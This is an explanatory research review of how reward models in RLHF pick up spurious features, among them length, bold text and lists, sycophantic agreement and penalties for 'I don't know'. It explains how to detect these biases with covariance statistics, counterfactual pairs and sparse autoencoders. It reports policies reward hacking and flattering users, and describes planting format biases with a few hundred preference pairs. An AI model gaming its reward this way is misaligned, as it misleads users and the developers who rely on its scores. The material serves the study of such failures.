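# Inspecting reward models for spurious features before policy optimization

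## How a reward model's preferences reach the policy

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to represent how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The reward model learns from these comparisons. Developers then train a second network, the language model that writes the answers, to produce answers with high rewards. This language model is called the policy, and this stage of training is called policy optimization. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

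Reward models learn more from human comparisons than people intend. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, the reward will rise with length even when the extra words add nothing, and training will push the policy toward whatever raises the reward. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, list familiar results: flattery of the user's opinions, overlong responses, and answers that are more convincing but no more accurate. They argue that developers could fix such faults earlier by finding them in the reward model before optimizing any language model against it. How far that can work depends on how the reward model's preferences affect the policy's behaviour.

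### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually begins as an ordinary language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers attach a small linear layer that turns the model's final hidden state into a single number. In the standard recipe, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), that number comes from the last token of the response, and the outputs at earlier tokens go unused. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator or a carefully prompted language model labels the better response in each pair.

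The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to labels. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers response 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

the logistic function of the gap. Equal scores mean 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the label in the data, so that the gaps come to match how often judges prefer one response to the other.

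Only differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt matter here. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 7 on one prompt and 4 on another carries no information about which answer is better. The size of a difference within a prompt represents log-odds, so counting which label wins more often can mislead someone looking for biases. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They prove that, when the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing response beating a correcting one is positive. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is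 then about −0.09, so the reward leans slightly toward correction even though agreement wins most of the comparisons.

### Spurious features and reward hacking

A feature is any measurable property of a response, such as its length, the number of bold headings or whether it agrees with the user. A feature is spurious if it raises the reward without making the response better, and a reward model has a bias if it consistently rewards such a feature. Reward hacking occurs during policy optimization, when the policy gains reward through spurious features or loopholes while the quality that developers wanted stops improving or declines.

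*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines spurious features more strictly. A feature is spurious if, with the prompt and all other listed features held fixed, the expected true quality of a response does not depend on it. The reward model only approximates this true quality. Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on the audit distribution, which is the set of prompts and responses on which someone inspects the reward model. Some features, such as length, are hard to classify. A three-word answer to a question about tax law is probably bad, so length carries some information about quality, and the definition may class it as relevant even where a reward model rewards it too much. Lamparth and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of caution. They also stress that more data will not remove the ambiguity, because many different reward functions fit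 the same comparisons, and some of them attribute a relevant feature's effect to a spurious one.

### The training objective and its optimum

Policy optimization does not simply maximize reward. It maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where the reference policy is usually the language model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes a response than the reference does. It is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, a price on movement away from the reference.

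This problem has an exact solution for each prompt, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in a few lines. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, add a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero. The logarithm of policy over reference must then equal r/β plus a constant, which gives

optimal policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

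with x the prompt, y the response and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every extra β of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e. As β goes to zero, all the probability gathers on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference could produce at all. Because only the ratio r/β appears, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can nevertheless train different policies.

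Because of the exponential, a small bias in the reward can change the policy a lot. Suppose a certain word appears in 2% of the reference policy's responses and adds 0.5 to the reward, all else equal. This is a mild preference, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a judge would pick the response with the word 62% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds of the word are multiplied by exp(0.5/0.1) = e⁵, or about 148, and rise from 2:98 to roughly 3:1. At the optimum, the word therefore appears in about 75% of responses. The average reward rises by 0.37, while the penalty is only 0.24. The share would be about 20% with β at 0.2 and 99.8% with β at 0.05.

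The objective above favors the 75%, but a real training run may get only part of the way there. The common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, raise the probability of sampled responses that scored better than expected. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that these algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective. Developers also stop training after a finite number of steps.

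Best-of-N applies a reward model without any training: draw N responses from a policy and keep the one with the highest reward. If nothing but the word distinguished the responses, the winner would contain it whenever any of the N did, which happens 28% of the time for N = 16 and 73% for N = 64. Other differences between responses compete with the word in practice and hold the share down. (The KL divergence from the original policy grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N.)

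### The covariance rule

The optimum describes the end of the process. For inspection, the beginning is more useful, because there a simple rule links scores to behaviour. Write λ for 1/β and let it grow from zero, so that the optimal policy moves gradually away from the reference. Differentiating the average of any feature f along this path gives

rate of change of the average of f = Cov(f, r),

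the covariance of the feature with the reward under the current policy, taken among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. The feature rises if the responses that have more of it also tend to score higher. Nobody needs to know why they score higher.

For the word in the example, the covariance at the start is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5, or 0.0098. Extrapolating linearly to λ = 10 takes the word from 2% to 12%, far short of 75%, because the rate grows as the word spreads. At a share of one half, the rate is thirteen times what it was at the start. The rule therefore gives the direction and initial speed of the change but predicts the final level poorly. Under the rule, a feature that never occurs in the policy's samples also has zero covariance, so its frequency cannot change, however highly the reward model would score it.

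Shapira and colleagues proved a version of the rule for weak optimization and tested whether it predicts the direction in which sycophancy changes. They took a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Under best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. Their theory also shows that the average rewards determine the direction only while optimization is weak. Under stronger optimization, a few rare agreeing responses with extreme scores can reverse it.

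### Why editing one feature gives a different answer

A natural way to find out what a reward model rewards is to compare its scores on counterfactual pairs, two responses that differ as nearly as possible in only one feature. The average difference estimates the feature's causal effect on the reward. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* why this is the right measurement for understanding the reward model. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored all the reviews. Comparing average scores made an opening vowel appear to lower the score, and the apparent effect grew as they added more typos, although the reward model presumably doesn't score reviews on their first letter. Their method rewrites each review twice so that the rewriter's accidental corrections cancel out, and it estimated the effect to be near zero.

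Suppose a policy wrote those reviews. Training would reduce typos, and at first it would also reduce opening vowels, because the two occur together. The policy's first change in a feature f depends on Cov(f, r), the covariance between f and the reward r within each prompt. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the difference between the average scores with and without the feature, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that have it. Comparing those averages within each prompt therefore gives the direction of the policy's first change, even though the same comparison misleads about the reward model. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, Cov(f, r) combines the effect of f with the effects of the features that tend to occur with it. Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how their causal measure carries over to the behaviour of a model trained on the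 reward.

Training can give a model traits that its reward does not target. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and put a hint from "another person" in each prompt. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. It did not when the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints in training. The paper compares this to Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which were bred only for tameness but within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats. It distinguishes the effect from reward hacking because the reward had no flaw to exploit.

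In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the distinction matters in practice in one setting. They retrained copies of a reward model to raise or lower the reward for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then used samples from the current policy to make two forecasts of what a 1.7-billion-parameter policy would do under each edited copy. One used the covariance of each feature with the change in reward. The other combined deletion effects (the drop in score when a feature is removed and every other character is kept) with how the features occur together. They fixed both forecasts before the first of 54 training runs.

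After 200 steps, the covariance forecast accounted for 82% of the standardized change in headers, list markers and length, and the deletion forecast accounted for 50%. Both predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 out of 20 cases. Nearly all the difference between them came from length, where the covariance forecast accounted for 84% of the change and the deletion forecast for 7%. Responses with headers tended to be longer, so a reward model that rewarded headers more also favored longer responses. The deletion forecast missed this because length is not a feature that can be deleted. Single deletions also understated the total effect of formatting. Removing headers and bold lowered reward by 0.174 standard deviations and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028, but removing all three lowered it by 0.485.

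These results have several limitations. Under a rule set in advance, the analysis excluded two of the eight edited reward models, for which response length grew uncontrollably. The policy also moved much less than the theory of the optimum implies: the fitted multipliers on the covariance were between 41 and 49, compared with 1/β = 200. The same method was less successful at predicting the gap between the reward and the scores of stronger judges, which is closer to reward hacking than any count of headers. It ranked the edits almost perfectly over steps 20–30 (a rank correlation of 0.94), but the order had largely reversed by steps 160–200 (−0.77). For three ordinary replacements of the reward model, the predicted order held throughout. All of these results come from one small policy and one family of reward models.

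### Ways of looking, and what counts as anticipation

Statistics on scores relate the reward to a measurable feature, either across a set of responses or across counterfactual pairs. Internal methods read the reward model's activations with a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe is a direction that separates examples with a property from examples without it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a sum of a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. In automated search, a language model describes possible biases in words, and a program tests each one on rewritten responses. Pilot runs inspect the outputs of optimization that takes little compute, such as training a small policy against the reward for a few steps. Only pilot runs sample the policy-induced distribution, which is the distribution of responses that a policy gives after optimization.

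A finding from any of these counts as a prediction of reward hacking if someone recorded it before seeing the trained policy, it specified a feature and a direction precisely enough to be proved wrong, and training then moved the feature that way without a matching gain in quality. Forecasting the size of the change, or the step at which hacking becomes common, is a harder test. Agreement found afterwards is weaker evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also applied their covariance to 13 earlier modifications of a reward signal and matched the observed ranking with a correlation of 0.97 at step 100, but they knew the outcomes when they designed that computation, and they label it retrospective. The equation that Soubki and colleagues use tracks changes in behaviour very closely but, as they point out, cannot forecast them, because it needs the policy's probabilities from after each update.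 False alarms also make an audit less useful, since a list of forty biases, of which the policy exploits two, gives readers little idea of where to look.

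## Length and formatting: biases visible in the scores, and what training did with them

Length is the easiest feature of a response to measure and was among the first that researchers followed from reward models into trained policies. By 2023 several groups had noticed that language models write longer answers after RLHF, and had mostly attributed this to PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard RL algorithm of the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced it mainly to the reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent reward models penalize verbosity, so the 2023 results are dated in that respect. They are still useful because, for a dozen reward models, they include both the measured length bias and the length of the answers after training.

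### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has 19,600 human-rated examples of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies that a language model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful, so the labels are synthetic. They trained a reward model and then a policy on each set, starting from 7-billion-parameter Llama models. The model used to start the policy had already been trained to imitate example answers.

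PPO raised the reward and lengthened the average answer in all three settings, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the reward gain came from the extra length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. The weighted average of these differences estimates how much PPO raised the reward at a fixed length. On WebGPT it was 0.02 out of a total gain of 0.82, or about 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

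The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the WebGPT answers from before and after training hardly overlap in length, so few buckets contain enough of both. A run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers closer to their original length, gave 15%. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the limit of 256 tokens, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more. The method also can't distinguish padding from useful detail. As *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

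A second experiment replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens. L was set to 156 on WebGPT. Language models from OpenAI, prompted to imitate human annotators, then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. The length-only policy won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policy trained by ordinary PPO with the learned reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%. In these comparisons, training with the learned reward model had little or no advantage over rewarding length alone.

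The judges may favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% with 141 tokens, while the length-only policy won 56% with 118. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run also lowered its win rate, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive filler, so a policy that must write more has to become more descriptive.

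### Interventions on PPO and on the reward model

They then tried four ways to stop the lengthening by changing PPO: tripling the KL coefficient, replacing overlong answers in each batch, subtracting a penalty for length, and rescaling rewards by their running mean and standard deviation. Every run that converged still produced longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than standard PPO. Replacing long answers converged only on WebGPT, and the length penalty only on RLCD. (Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty also made a small policy overconfident.) Rescaling did best on WebGPT, where answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and the judges rated them about the same as standard PPO's, so the extra hundred or so tokens apparently didn't improve the answers.

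In the raw comparisons, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. These imbalances are mild, yet the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. WebGPT had the weakest imbalance but the strongest correlation, so the label counts did not predict which reward model's scores would correlate most with length. Singhal and colleagues found that each reward model was unsure about most of its own training pairs. Where it was confident, it tended to favour the longer answer, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong. They think the models had trouble learning anything deeper from most pairs and relied on a small set of easy examples in which length predicted the label.

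They tested three fixes. Balancing discards pairs until the longer answer is preferred half the time at every size of length gap. Random pairing adds comparisons in which a poor answer to the right question is preferred to a good answer to some other question. Truncation drops about half the pairs, chosen by how confidently an earlier reward model had ranked them. The table gives the within-prompt correlation between length and reward, and the average length after PPO.

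| Reward model | WebGPT (start: 100 tokens) | Stack (start: 203) | RLCD (start: 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72; 230 tokens | 0.55; 257 tokens | 0.67; 94 tokens |
| Balanced | −0.13; no policy reported | −0.09; 148 tokens | 0.62; 82 tokens |
| Random pairing | 0.35; 139 tokens | 0.37; 256 tokens | 0.43; 112 tokens |
| Truncated | 0.67; 141 tokens | 0.31; 244 tokens | 0.57; 97 tokens |

The sign of the correlation matches the direction of the change in length for all eleven policies. But ten of the correlations are positive, so always guessing "longer" would have been right ten times. The balanced Stack model is more informative because its correlation was slightly negative and its policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model. The judges preferred those answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time. The result for a harmlessness reward model is consistent with this, since its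 correlation was about −0.3 and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers.

The size of the correlation predicted much less. On RLCD, random pairing had the lowest correlation of the four but produced the longest answers. This is unsurprising because a correlation doesn't measure how widely the rewards vary, and the optimal policy depends on the reward differences divided by β. Singhal and colleagues also recorded no forecasts. They measured the correlations to explain lengthening they had already seen, so by the standard set earlier, the agreement was found after the fact.

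### Correlation within a prompt and across prompts

Each correlation in the table was computed across eight responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. Researchers often use a quicker method, scoring responses to many different prompts and computing one correlation across all of them. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) presents length bias in this pooled form, as a plot of 4,000 outputs. The two measures can differ even in sign, and the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for training.

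To see why, split the pooled covariance between a feature f and the reward r into two parts (assuming equally many responses per prompt):

pooled Cov(f, r) = average within-prompt Cov(f, r) + Cov(prompt's mean f, prompt's mean r).

The first part is the covariance that sets the policy's initial direction. The second part compares prompts with one another, and is positive if prompts that call for long answers also receive high scores. The policy can't exploit this second part because its outputs don't affect which prompts it receives.

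Suppose a factual question gets answers of 10 and 20 tokens with rewards 2 and 1, and a request for an essay gets answers of 300 and 400 tokens with rewards 6 and 5. The shorter answer gets the higher reward both times, but the correlation between length and reward, pooled across prompts, is +0.91. Subtracting 6 from both essay rewards changes the pooled correlation to −0.95, without changing the optimal policy or any comparison between answers to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry training does not determine this per-prompt constant, so part of any pooled correlation is arbitrary. Lamparth and colleagues note that the same problem affects regression estimates of how much a reward model relies on a feature. Subtracting each prompt's average from both length and reward before pooling removes the problem.

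The algorithm GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. *Cliff* (2026) derives that, when the reward is correctness, GRPO pushes toward longer answers exactly when the correct answers in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. The lengths of answers to other prompts don't affect this.

The two measures can differ greatly. *PIKA* (2025) reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, so some preference for length remains within prompts, but length determines the winner on few of them. Pooling can also hide differences between types of prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) correlates response length with judges' ratings of sycophancy. The correlation is +0.178 when all prompts are pooled, but +0.548 for prompts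 in which the user appeals to authority and −0.163 for prompts in which the user seeks praise.

Fein and colleagues show that a length correction can target the wrong quantity. They tested a published calibration method on five reward models, each scoring 64 candidate answers to every prompt in a set of general instructions. The method estimates how reward varies with length over pooled responses and subtracts the estimate. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over pooled responses, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 within prompts. One reward model that had slightly favoured longer answers (+0.088) clearly favoured shorter ones (−0.228) after the correction. On grade-school mathematics, where answers can be checked, best-of-64 accuracy with another of the reward models fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

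A sound length test samples several responses per prompt, preferably from the policy about to be trained, and correlates length with reward within each prompt's responses. The correlation includes the effects of other features that vary with length, as it should when the goal is to predict drift during training.

### Which formats judges and reward models favoured

Formatting is almost as easy to count as length. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) first counted it in existing comparisons. When people chose between chatbots on the public site Chatbot Arena, bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning responses and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 39% and 32%. When GPT-4 was the judge, on the AlpacaEval benchmark, bold text appeared in 43% of winners and 17% of losers, a much wider gap. These counts can't isolate the effect of formatting, because models that write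 better answers may also format them more.

Zhang and colleagues made counterfactual pairs by taking responses that contained a given format and removing only the format. They had each judge or reward model choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs per format. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the formatted version won, counting ties as half a win.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link |
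|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |

With 200 pairs, a preference rate between about 43% and 57% is compatible with no preference. All five models favoured bold text, but they differed on nearly every other feature. FsfairX rejected emojis 85% of the time, while GPT-4 favoured them, so an auditor could not have assumed that one reward model's biases applied to another.

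These percentages measure how consistent a preference is and are a poor guide to its size. Two responses that differ only in bold text may have almost equal rewards, but the bold one would still win every time if its bonus were a hundredth of a point. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which formatting outweighed content. In one, GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about the shadow of a 60-metre building with the sun 22° above the horizon. It ranked the slightly more rigorous answer higher until the other answer had bold text. They present these examples as illustrations and don't estimate how often this happens.

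### Installing a format preference with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues planted a format bias in preference data to follow it from the data to the policy. They started with at most 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, and removed every example that contained the format. They then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version was preferred, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

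With no planted pairs, the reward model trained on cleaned UltraFeedback data preferred the formatted version 57.5% of the time for bold and 51% for lists. Adding bold pairs equal to 0.35% of the data raised the figure for bold to 66%, and adding 0.7%, or about 500 pairs at most, raised it to 88%. Lists needed even fewer pairs. Adding 0.14% raised their figure to 71.5%, though adding 1.4% raised it only to 79.5%. So little data was probably enough because the cleaned dataset contained no examples that contradicted the planted ones. This makes the result less alarming for ordinary datasets, in which formatted answers sometimes lose. But a reward model trained on the uncleaned data, with nothing planted, favoured bold 89% of the time and lists 92.5%.

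Deleting all comparisons that involve formatting is a poor remedy, because in a later experiment it removed 57% of the data and lowered the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark. Training a second output to absorb the formatting signal reduced both preferences to between 50% and 57%, and the best version lost little accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used that reward model to re-rank existing chatbots, but do not report training a policy against it.

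### What best-of-N and training did with the formats

The planted biases affected the policy in every test, but the size of the effect varied widely. Best-of-N had a modest effect. With the reward model that favoured both formats, going from one candidate to 256 raised the share of selected responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If bold text had been the only difference affecting the scores, and equally likely on every prompt, eight candidates would have been enough to raise its share to 99%. Differences in content evidently affected the scores more than one might expect from the 83% win rate on counterfactual pairs.

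Training changed a different starting model much more. This model initially used bold in only 0.37% of its responses and lists in 27%. Zhang and colleagues trained it against the same reward model in three ways. Two used DPO (direct preference optimization), which adjusts the policy on pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses in advance. In the iterative version, the policy wrote new ones after each of three rounds.

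| Policy | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Grade-school maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |

The covariance rule helps explain the difference between offline and iterative DPO. For each prompt, offline DPO compared the best and worst of five responses from the starting model. At 0.37% per response, fewer than 2% of prompts would have had any bold text among the five, so the bias could affect almost none of the comparisons. Once bold is more common, the same reward difference increases its use faster, because the factor p(1 − p) is about fifty times larger at 27% than at 0.37%. After its first round, which used a third of the prompts, iterative DPO showed about as much format bias as offline DPO did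 after all of them. An audit that used only the starting model's responses would have found very little bold text to score, even though bold later became about seventy times more common.

It is harder to say whether this was reward hacking. The win rates in the table more than doubled, but the judge was GPT-4, which favours bold text, and controlling for length doesn't correct for that. The mathematics scores, which this bias doesn't affect, improved under iterative DPO and fell under PPO. The experiments do show that training moved the models toward easily counted features, in the direction the reward scores indicated. As with length, this is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because Zhang and colleagues had planted the biases and knew what to look for.

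Counterfactual pairs also failed to predict one change. The reward model with nothing planted showed almost no preference for lists (51%), but lists became more common when Zhang and colleagues used it for best-of-N, and again when they used it for offline DPO on a model that already formatted heavily. Responses with lists probably had other properties that this reward model scored highly, such as more detail, and deleting the list markers leaves those properties in place.

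## Sparse autoencoders on reward models

The tests for length and formatting worked because people already suspected those features and could count them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may help when researchers don't know which features to test. They can find the latents (the units of the SAE's dictionary) that affect the reward most, then read the texts that activate them. It is harder to judge whether such findings predict the effects of policy training, because hardly anyone who has used SAEs on a reward model has then trained a policy against that model.

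### How the autoencoder works

While a reward model reads a response, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, the activation, for every token. The vector has about 4,000 entries in a model with 7 billion parameters. Single entries rarely match anything a person would recognize, because the model spreads many concepts over the same entries. An SAE rewrites the activation x in two steps, which Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, write as

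z = σ(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder W_enc turns x into a much longer vector z, the nonlinear function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and the decoder W_dec rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the rest. Each entry zᵢ is one latent. When a latent is active, it adds to the activation along the direction dᵢ, its column in the decoder, so x is approximately b plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ over a few dozen active latents.

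Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping z sparse. Some researchers enforce sparsity by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z, while Shi and colleagues keep only the 64 largest of 16,384 entries and set the rest to zero. Neither method uses the reward, so the dictionary represents whatever helps reconstruct the activations, and most of its latents may have little to do with the score.

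### Estimating a latent's effect on the reward

The direct test is to delete a latent, run the rest of the reward model and see how the score changes. Doing this for tens of thousands of latents on thousands of texts takes too long, so researchers first use an approximation called attribution patching. Let g be the gradient of the reward with respect to the activation, which gives the rate at which the reward changes as each entry changes. Deleting latent i subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation, so the reward changes by approximately

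−zᵢ (g · dᵢ).

A single backward pass through the reward model gives g at every token, and with it an estimate for every latent in the layer.

The estimate fails where the reward is not linear in a latent's activation. Suppose a latent raises the reward by 2 per unit of activation up to an activation of 1, and has no further effect above that. In a text where its activation is 3, deleting it lowers the reward by 2, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between 3 and 0. With four evenly spaced points, at 2.625, 1.875, 1.125 and 0.375, only the last has a nonzero gradient. The average is 0.5, so the estimated drop is 1.5. Researchers then delete the highest-ranked latents one by one to measure their true effects. This check removes false positives, but it can't recover a latent that the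 approximation ranked too low to be tested.

At the last layer, the reward is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with weights w, so each latent contributes zᵢ(w · dᵢ), and w · dᵢ can be computed without running the model again. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, provides software for this and tests whether such contributions are reliable. In two reward models, Nadaf compared each attention and feed-forward block's contribution to the sum with the change in reward from swapping that block's activations between a preferred and a rejected response. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, so the contributions did not show which blocks mattered. The test covered blocks rather than latents, but the result is a good reason to check a latent's contribution by deleting the latent.

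Deleting a latent can also change the score through reconstruction error, because some methods replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus the latent. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by passing a reward model's activations through existing SAEs, built for the underlying language model, without deleting any latents. The reward still changed by 0.65 to 1.14 in the first ten layers and erratically in later layers. Subtracting the latent's contribution, zᵢdᵢ, from the original activation avoids the problem.

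### The latents in a GPT-J reward model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, applied these steps to an open reward model based on GPT-J, with about 7 billion parameters. The model was trained on HH, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained SAEs with 32,000 latents each on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH conversations. They scored the HH pairs and kept the 2,000 with the largest reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. They used attribution patching with four-step integrated gradients to narrow 32,000 latents to 300, then deleted those 300 one at a time. This takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to delete all 32,000 one at a time.

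One latent responded to "I don't know". Deleting this latent raised the reward of one preferred response from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response did not activate the latent, so its score stayed the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the change multiplies the preferred response's odds of winning by about 3.4. Riggs and Brinkmann then wrote test cases. In one, the intended answer was "I don't know", but it scored −7.19, lower than an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France.

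Several latents responded to pieces of web addresses, such as the slashes after "https:" or ".com", and all of these latents lowered the reward. Made-up links also scored below the irrelevant fact about Paris. Other latents raised the reward for politeness. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score, and so did adding a statement that the user was right and the assistant wrong. That statement also raised scores on questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

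The latents accounted for only part of these effects. Deleting the five strongest URL latents did not close the gap between links and other answers. Deleting three latents for conceding lowered the reward, but it stayed above that of the plain answer. Deleting four latents for thanks returned the score to that of the plain answer in only two of about a dozen edited versions. Riggs and Brinkmann do not give a percentage for the unexplained share of the reward, saying only that a couple of hours' work did not account for all of it. Some of the missing effect probably lies in latents they did not find. When they looked into a penalty for repeated text, they found a second latent that responded to the punctuation after the repetition, and deleting both latents closed most of the remaining gap. The SAEs were also poorer in later layers, where Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that activations may not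 be sparse sums at all.

### Whether reading the answers would find as much

A commenter on the post objected that people at AI companies already find strong spurious features, including length, without SAEs, by looking for patterns in high-scoring answers and then editing an answer to check that the pattern raises its score. The commenter asked whether the SAEs had found anything this method would miss.

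Riggs replied that he had little confidence that his current method could find spurious features across a large dataset on its own, since it had missed some that affected the reward. He expected it to do better when comparing two answers, one with an unjustifiably high score. The latents that differ between the two answers suggest explanations for the score, and they also show what else an edit has changed. For example, someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also remove its final punctuation, which this reward model rewards separately. The argument is plausible and resembles the case for careful counterfactual pairs, but neither side ran the comparison, and automated search is a harder baseline to beat than a person reading answers.

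Another commenter counted strings in the HH training data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. This partly supports the objection, because a simple count was enough to confirm that the reward model penalizes links and to trace the penalty to the training data. But the commenter knew which strings to count only from examining the latents.

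The test cases also differ from what a policy would write. Riggs thought that the assistant in HH probably never says "Thank you. My pleasure" in a single reply, since "My pleasure" follows thanks from the user. If a policy never produces the phrase, training cannot amplify it. Conceding to the user is more likely to appear in ordinary samples, so training would be more likely to amplify it. Nobody trained a policy against this reward model, so neither guess can be checked. One commenter also expected a reward model behind a product like ChatGPT to be less crude than this one.

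### Using latents to choose training pairs

A reward model learns its preferences from comparison data, and researchers have also used SAEs to study that data. Movva and colleagues do this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. Shi and colleagues use a reward model's SAE latents to find the comparison pairs that teach it about safety.

They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, and then an SAE on activations three quarters of the way through each model. For each latent they added up its activation over all preferred responses, h⁺, and over all rejected ones, h⁻, and computed

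s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across latents and keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top latents for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. (On 500 random latents, it gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.) Shi and colleagues kept 32 latents. They then ranked the training pairs by how much more strongly the preferred response activated the safe latents, and less strongly the unsafe ones, than the rejected response did.

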